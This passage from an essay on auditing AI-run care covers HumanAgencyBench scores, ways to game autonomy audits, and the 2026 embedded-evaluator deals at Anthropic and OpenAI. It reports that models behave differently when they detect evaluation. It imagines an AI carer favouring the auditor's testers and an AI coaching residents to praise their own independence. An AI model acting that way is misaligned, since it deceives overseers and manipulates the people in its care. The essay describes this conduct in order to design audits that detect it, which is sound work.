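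| Encourage learning | Helping a student work out an answer without giving it away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to be the user's partner or professional adviser, and explaining why | 33.0% |

For each of six behaviours, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate tests. The researchers cut these to 500 per behaviour, or 3,000 in all, using automated quality checks and a method for picking varied examples. Another model then scored each reply, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault on a list.

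To check this automated judge, the researchers asked 468 people to rate 900 of the replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. The judge's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the other raters was only 0.32. The judge was therefore a better guide to average opinion than one person would be, but people also disagreed considerably about what supports agency.

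Scores varied widely between versions. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%, so an auditor would have to repeat the tests after every update. Small changes in wording could matter too. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% for asking clarifying questions, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, including a limit on the length of the reply. An AI caregiver that does well on a standard test might likewise do badly in Ruth's kitchen.

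The researchers warn developers not to treat the scores as targets, and note that some users may prefer an assistant that scores lower. Joan probably would, because an AI with full marks for deferring important decisions might keep handing back decisions she had deliberately given it. The tests also cover only single replies, and they measure the AI's conduct, not the user's situation. An AI could score well by asking Ruth excellent questions about where she wants to live, even if she has nowhere else to go.

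### Passing without deserving to

Goodhart's law applies to measures of autonomy as much as to measures of satisfaction once the institution knows how the audit works. The easiest way to game them would be to offer trivial choices. The institution could let everyone choose from a hundred breakfasts and curtain fabrics, then report a large rise in decisions per person. To prevent this, the auditor could ask people outside the institution to list about sixty decisions that matter to them, then draw eight at random each year after the institution has submitted its figures. If the institution prepared by giving people a real say in all sixty, it would deserve a high score.

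Coaching is harder to detect. Staff might tell residents what the auditor hopes to hear, or an AI might occasionally remark how nice it is that Ruth always decides for herself. A stock phrase is easier to teach than a detailed account of events, so the auditor should ask for details such as when Ruth last changed something, who objected, and how long it took. Relatives can confirm some of the answers. But if the coaching has gone on for years and Ruth believes it, no interviewer can distinguish her answer from a view she reached by herself, and there is no countermeasure.

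An institution can inflate its count of honoured refusals by making offers it expects people to turn down. Suppose it offers Ruth ten lectures on drainage every month, expecting a 3% chance that she will accept any one of them. She turns them all down, and the log shows 120 honoured refusals a year. The auditor can correct for this by counting only the refusals beyond what the institution's own forecasts predict, which in Ruth's case should be 9.7 a month. The institution would have to deposit its forecasts with an outside body before making the offers, so that it couldn't write them afterwards to suit the results.

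An AI might also notice when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. If an AI carer recognised the auditor's testers, it could approve their applications in a day and leave everyone else waiting. Residents could make the test requests themselves, at random times, so that any request might be part of the audit. This would work better for Owen than for Ruth, because a sudden request from her for a fortnight by the sea would be so unusual that the AI might suspect a test.

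The most serious problem is that the institution could shape what people want before anyone measures it. The auditor could require a permanent record of everything the institution suggested to each person and everything it could have suggested but didn't. She could also compare people who grew up in its care with recent arrivals, or arrange for some randomly chosen young people to spend time living elsewhere. All of these help as long as there are places where people live under different care. If everyone had grown up under similar care, she would still have the record, but nobody could tell what people would have wanted without the suggestions, so it would be misleading to call the record a safeguard.

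An honest auditor would therefore report that she had found no sign of managed contentment, and stop short of certifying that people were flourishing.

### What the audit costs the people in it

An audit has to look into Ruth's life to find out how free she is, and being watched can make her less free. *HumanAgencyBench* avoids this problem by using simulated users, but an audit of care can't. *ComBodied Agents* gives the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, become confused, felt side effects or decided not to take it. Only the last counts as a refusal for the audit, but an observer would have to learn much more about the person to tell which it was. The same proposal lists excessive surveillance among the risks of AI care.

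Watching people for a few randomly chosen days is less intrusive than recording them all year. Residents could also keep their own logs and release only totals. They should be able to refuse to take part without losing anything. However, those who refuse may be the people who care most about their freedom, and the results would then leave them out.

For sensitive questions there is an old survey method called randomised response. The auditor asks whether people have accepted something in the past month because they were afraid to refuse it. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and says yes if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what an individual yes means. If 58% say yes, the estimated share who were really afraid is

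(0.58 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 16%.

The method makes the estimate less precise. With 200 people, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and reducing it to about 4 takes 2,000 people. The institution must not be able to see the coins, and the method would be no use with the retired teacher.

Scoring autonomy has another drawback, which mostly affects people like Joan. If the institution gains marks whenever residents make decisions, it has a reason to stop planning her weeks and send her a list of questions every Monday. She would enjoy fewer of her choices, even though she made more of them. The American rule's phrase "does not regiment" is useful here, since a home could easily make independence another scheduled activity. Giving credit only for what people are able to decide would remove most of that incentive, but the institution might still pester Joan with reminders of her rights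 to prove that she knew them. One reminder a year, from somebody outside the institution, might be enough.

### Who should do the auditing

In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices to study dangerous behaviour by AI models. The companies controlled most of the evidence, and auditors of AI care would face a similar problem.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic argued that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff. Critics still saw possible conflicts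 of interest, pointed to the record of the auditing industry, and wanted stronger government regulation.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in preset categories. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

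The arrangement was soon tested in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

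OpenAI's evaluators got narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, with protocols covering conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected records. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to employee-level access.

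Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but thought the programme fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying one of the four, Goodfire, which turned it down.

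An auditor of AI care could accept some of these terms, such as security checks on her staff, but she could not let the institution choose which residents she talks to. An approved list would probably include Ruth's choir and leave out anyone who had quarrelled with the staff. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It is sensible to look for independent evidence, but if the only alternative were the institution's confirmation, many residents' accounts of being quietly discouraged would never be published, because such conversations leave little evidence. The right to redact should belong mostly to the residents, since the private facts in the report would be about them.

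Operational independence would be the hardest requirement to meet. An auditor cared for by the institution she audits would depend on it for her flat and her medicine, and perhaps for her mother's. Auditors from another institution or country would be safer, as long as the institution being audited did not provide care everywhere. Residents chosen by lot could also join the audit team, because they would notice things that a visitor would miss, but their own housing and care would need legal protection.

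Someone with power over the institution must also see the evidence the public can't see. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For AI care, a court or regulator outside the institution would be a better recipient, if it could order the institution to release Ruth's money and records within a month instead of a year.
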